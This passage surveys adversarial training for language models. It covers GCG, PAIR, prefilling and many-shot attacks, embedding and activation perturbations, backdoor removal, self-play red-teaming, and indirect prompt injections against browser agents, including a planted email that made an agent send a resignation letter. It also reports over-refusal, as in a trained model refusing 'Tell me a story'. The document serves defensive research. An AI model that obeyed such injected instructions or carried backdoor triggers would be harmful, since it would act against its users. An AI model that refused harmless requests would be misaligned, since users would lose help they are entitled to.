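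Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the training made the classifier more robust to attacks like those it trained on but did not eliminate failures. They called for stronger and more varied attacks. They also credited much of the system's reliability to a strict threshold, which rejected a sentence if the classifier's injury score was above about 0.2%. With this threshold, the classifier missed 2 of the 2,447 injuries in a test set of 100,033 ordinary passages both before and after adversarial training, so the improvement did not show up in ordinary testing.

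The threshold also rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences. This mattered little here, because the story model could try up to 100 times, and people rated the filtered stories about as good as unfiltered ones. A chatbot that refused a quarter of harmless requests would be much less useful.

Labelling was harder on adversarial passages. Two labellers disagreed on 0.39% of ordinary passages and 10.2% of adversarial ones. Contractors were supposed to submit only passages they believed were injurious, but only 84% of the test passages written with the tool received that final label.

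The researchers also tried to train a language model as the adversary, but had no automatic way to tell whether it had succeeded. If a model could reliably recognise injuries that the classifier missed, they could have used that model as the classifier. They rewarded the adversary for making two classifiers disagree, but it often found harmless passages that one classifier wrongly rejected, and its output became repetitive.

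### Bounded perturbations inside the network

One way to avoid searching over text is to perturb the numbers that the network computes from it. A language model first converts each token into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, let the adversary shift every embedding in a harmful request by up to ε in the l-2 norm. It looks for the shift δ\* that makes a particular harmful reply most likely. Training then minimises

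E [ −log p(refusal | x + δ\*) + log p(harmful reply | x + δ\*) ] + E [ −log p(good reply | ordinary prompt) ]

The first term makes the refusal more likely under attack, and the second makes the harmful reply less likely. The third trains the model on ordinary conversations so that it doesn't learn to refuse everything. The second term could fall without limit as the harmful reply became less likely, so the researchers give almost no reward for lowering it past a cutoff.

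The radius was between 0.05 and 0.1 times the average length of an embedding, and the search took ten gradient steps, much like projected gradient descent on images. Two embeddings of average length at right angles to each other are about 1.4 times that length apart, which is at least 14 times the radius. The perturbation set therefore probably contains few real prompts other than the original, so only experiments could show whether training on it would help against attacks made of words.

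The method takes little computation because embeddings, unlike tokens, can change gradually. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁵ ways to add ten tokens to a prompt. The standard search, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses gradients to shortlist token changes and then tests them. An earlier training method that used GCG needed 2,565 forward passes through the network and 5 backward passes to produce one adversarial example. Xhonneux and colleagues needed 10 of each, and they estimate that their training used at least 299 times less computation overall.

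The training made all five models tested more robust to text attacks on average, though PAIR, an attack that uses a second language model to keep rewriting the prompt, still often succeeded against two of them. Fine-tuning one model without the perturbations gave no improvement, so the perturbations were necessary. However, the tests used only 40 harmful requests, and no model had more than 7 billion parameters.

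In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) applied perturbations deeper in the network, to its activations (the numbers that one layer passes to the next). They perturbed four evenly spaced layers, each with its own l-2 limit, only at the prompt's positions. They hoped that attacking the model's more abstract representations would remove harmful abilities that ordinary fine-tuning only hides.

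For Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, the attacks succeeded at these rates:

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training only | With perturbations of embeddings and activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rewriting by another model (PAIR) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Supplying the start of the reply | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Added tokens (GCG) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
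| Many examples in the prompt, plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

The model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. On Llama 2, the method used over 700 times fewer passes through the network than training with GCG, but only about 36 times fewer GPU hours, which are closer to what a developer pays for.

The same technique helped with backdoors, in which a secret trigger in the prompt turns off a model's safety training. Ordinary fine-tuning mostly failed to remove five such backdoors, but adding activation perturbations greatly weakened all five, even though the researchers did not train on the triggers. This is an advantage over searching through prompts, which would be unlikely to find an arbitrary trigger.

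These adversaries still aim at harmful replies chosen in advance. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that fixed targets produce a narrower range of harmful behaviour than real jailbreaks do. It instead searches for perturbations that change the model's behaviour in many ways. *MixAT* (2025) combines embedding perturbations with text-based attacks.

### Training against generated prompts

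*HarmBench* (2024) introduced R2D2, the compute-intensive method in these comparisons, and a standard test of 510 harmful requests and tasks. GCG took about 20 minutes to build one attack from scratch, so R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 prompts and improves them throughout training. At each step, it takes eight prompts from the pool, runs five rounds of GCG on them against the current model, and trains the model to refuse the resulting prompts. Every 50 steps, it resets a fifth of the pool to keep the prompts varied.

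GCG succeeded against the R2D2 model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B, one of the most robust open models at the time. The improvement was smaller for attacks that work differently from GCG. In tests by Xhonneux and colleagues, PAIR succeeded 40% of the time against the R2D2 model and 10% against a similar model trained with embedding perturbations.

The adversary can also be a language model that learns alongside the defender. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, introduced Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both roles:

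1. The attacker receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it. It tries to disguise a harmful request, or make a harmless one look suspicious.
2. The defender replies without seeing the attacker's reasoning.
3. A grading model judges whether the request was harmful, whether the reply was harmful, and whether the defender refused.
4. The defender earns a reward for avoiding harmful replies, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The attacker earns the opposite, plus a reward for keeping the original intent.

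The harmless requests are necessary because, without them, the defender could win by refusing everything.

A theorem accompanying the method shows that, in a simplified version of the game where a refusal always scores zero, the defender's reply to every possible prompt at equilibrium is safe according to the grader. The defender can guarantee a score of at least zero by refusing everything. If any prompt produced a reply that scored below zero, the attacker would do better by sending that prompt every time, so the players could not be at an equilibrium. But nobody has shown that training reaches an equilibrium, and the theorem does not rule out harmful replies that the grader scores as safe.

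The training reduced failures but did not come close to eliminating them. For Qwen2.5 14B, PAIR's success rate fell from 21.8% to 10.8%. The success rate of an attack that spreads its request over several turns fell only from 76% to 66%. One set of disguised harmful requests succeeded 37.2% of the time after self-play, compared with 50.5% after training on a fixed set of attacks. On another set of jailbreaks, self-play made no difference.

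Keeping the attacker strong and varied is a common difficulty. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trains the attacker first so that the defender doesn't dominate from the start. *CoER* (2026) trains the defender against past attackers as well as the current one, much as the double oracle methods keep old strategies.

### Unseen attacks, model size and compute

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) studied how size and compute affect robustness. They mostly used classifiers with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters, on tasks such as detecting spam. The attacks usually added ten tokens to the end of the text. The researchers assumed that this left the correct label unchanged. This was guaranteed in two tasks, and they checked samples from the others by hand. Grading was therefore much easier than it is for open-ended replies.

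Larger models were not consistently more robust without adversarial training. After adversarial training, attack success fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds on several tasks, and eventually to below 5%. Larger models needed fewer adversarial examples but more computation to reach a given level of robustness.

This robustness carried over less well to attacks that differed more from the one used in training. Training against GCG also protected models of every size against a weaker attack that adds tokens at the end of the text. When GCG inserted its tokens nine-tenths of the way through the text, larger models kept most of their robustness and smaller ones kept less. No model was reliably robust when the tokens came at the beginning.

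Attackers had the advantage at any fixed model size. When the defender doubled the compute used for adversarial training, the attacker needed less than twice as much to keep the same success rate. Larger models took more compute to attack, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues. They are extrapolating from classifiers, and evidence from chatbots is less encouraging. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found that size did not predict robustness across seven models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

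*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more favourable result from 2025, supported by theory and experiments. Training against added text of one length can protect a model against much longer additions, and the protected length grows as the square of the training length. This result covers longer attacks of the same kind, which is much narrower than robustness to any prompt.

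### Injected instructions in documents and web pages

Developers now use adversarial training in products that browse the web and handle email. *PIPETTE* (2026) describes pairing automated attacks with adversarial training as common practice in industry. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind fine-tuned its Gemini models this way and tested them with attacks adapted to the defence.

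OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using reinforcement learning to train an attacker against the company's browser agent. According to ITPro, OpenAI continuously trains new versions of the agent against its best attacker, prioritizing attacks that still succeed. In one demonstration, the attacker planted an email that led the agent to send a resignation letter when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* quotes the company as saying prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

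Anthropic trains its Claude models on prompt injections in simulated web pages and rewards them for recognising and refusing the instructions. When reporting on Claude Opus 4.5, the company wrote that even a 1% attack success rate "still represents meaningful risk".

Results have improved since then. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of attacks, the result would be consistent with a true success rate of up to 2.3%. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. An agent that reads thousands of pages a day could still encounter an injection that works, and a real attacker can keep trying. These results also don't separate the effect of adversarial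 training from that of other safeguards.

### Needless refusals

A model can resist every jailbreak by refusing every request, so robustness figures mean little without a measure of helpfulness. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story". Many harmful requests in its training data were phrased as commands, and the model seemed to have learned to refuse that phrasing. It answered politely worded requests, including harmful ones. Standard knowledge tests had not revealed the problem because they leave out the formatting that marks a prompt as part of a chat, and the model refused much less without that formatting.

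*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) offers a similar explanation for refusal training in general. Harmful requests also contain harmless words and phrases, and a model can learn to refuse whenever it sees them.

Estimates of how much activation-space training reduces helpfulness vary widely between tests. Sheshadri and colleagues reported that their Llama 3 model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests after this training. When Liu and colleagues compared it with Self-RedTeam on Llama 3.1, they found that activation-space training reduced the share of harmless requests answered from 92.4% to 0.4%. They used XSTest, which includes harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones. Sheshadri and colleagues used requests written by GPT-4 and detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, which could miss refusals worded differently. The base models also differed slightly, so the comparison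 can't isolate the cause of the gap, but a developer shouldn't rely on one test of helpfulness.

Self-RedTeam answered 94.8% in the same comparison. Its private reasoning step seems important for some models. On another set of harmless requests designed to look suspicious, the Llama version answered 93.6% with the reasoning step and 52.8% without it. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) also uses reasoning to reduce needless refusals. It trains one model to explore how it could produce an unsafe reply before giving a safe answer, which helps the model distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

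Good generalisation to new attacks does not prevent over-refusal. *AttentionSwitch* (2026), which adjusts selected parts of a network, rejected 96.4% of attacks on average after training on plain harmful requests without any jailbreaks, but its over-refusal rate was 10.3%.

### Grader error and attack diversity

An apparently successful attack on a language model may be the grader's mistake, whereas a successful attack on a correctly labelled image proves that the classifier can fail. Sheshadri and colleagues checked some results by hand and estimated that, in some cases, most of the attacks their grader marked as successful had failed, so their reported success rates may be too high.

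Repeated attempts make grader errors a bigger problem. Suppose a model never gives a harmful reply, but the grader wrongly flags 1% of its replies. If an attack counts as successful when any of 100 replies is flagged, and the errors are independent, the reported success rate will be 63%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found a real case in which the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after correcting for false alarms. It recommends collecting several flagged replies for each request before counting an attack as successful.

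Missed failures are more dangerous in training. If the grader scores some kind of harmful reply as safe, the attacker gets no reward for finding it and the defender gets no penalty for giving it. Training then doesn't correct the failure, and a test with the same grader won't reveal it. *HarmBench* therefore recommends testing with a grader that was not used in training. Liu and colleagues did this and still found improvements, so their model probably hadn't just learned to fool one grader. Different graders could still miss the same failures.

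The attacks also cover only a small part of what people can write. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic, out of 35 they looked for. Self-play spread the attacks more evenly, but they were still only as varied as if the attacker had used 4.6 tactics equally often. Training against such an attacker can make those tactics fail without affecting the others, much as KataGo learned to handle one kind of ring at a time.
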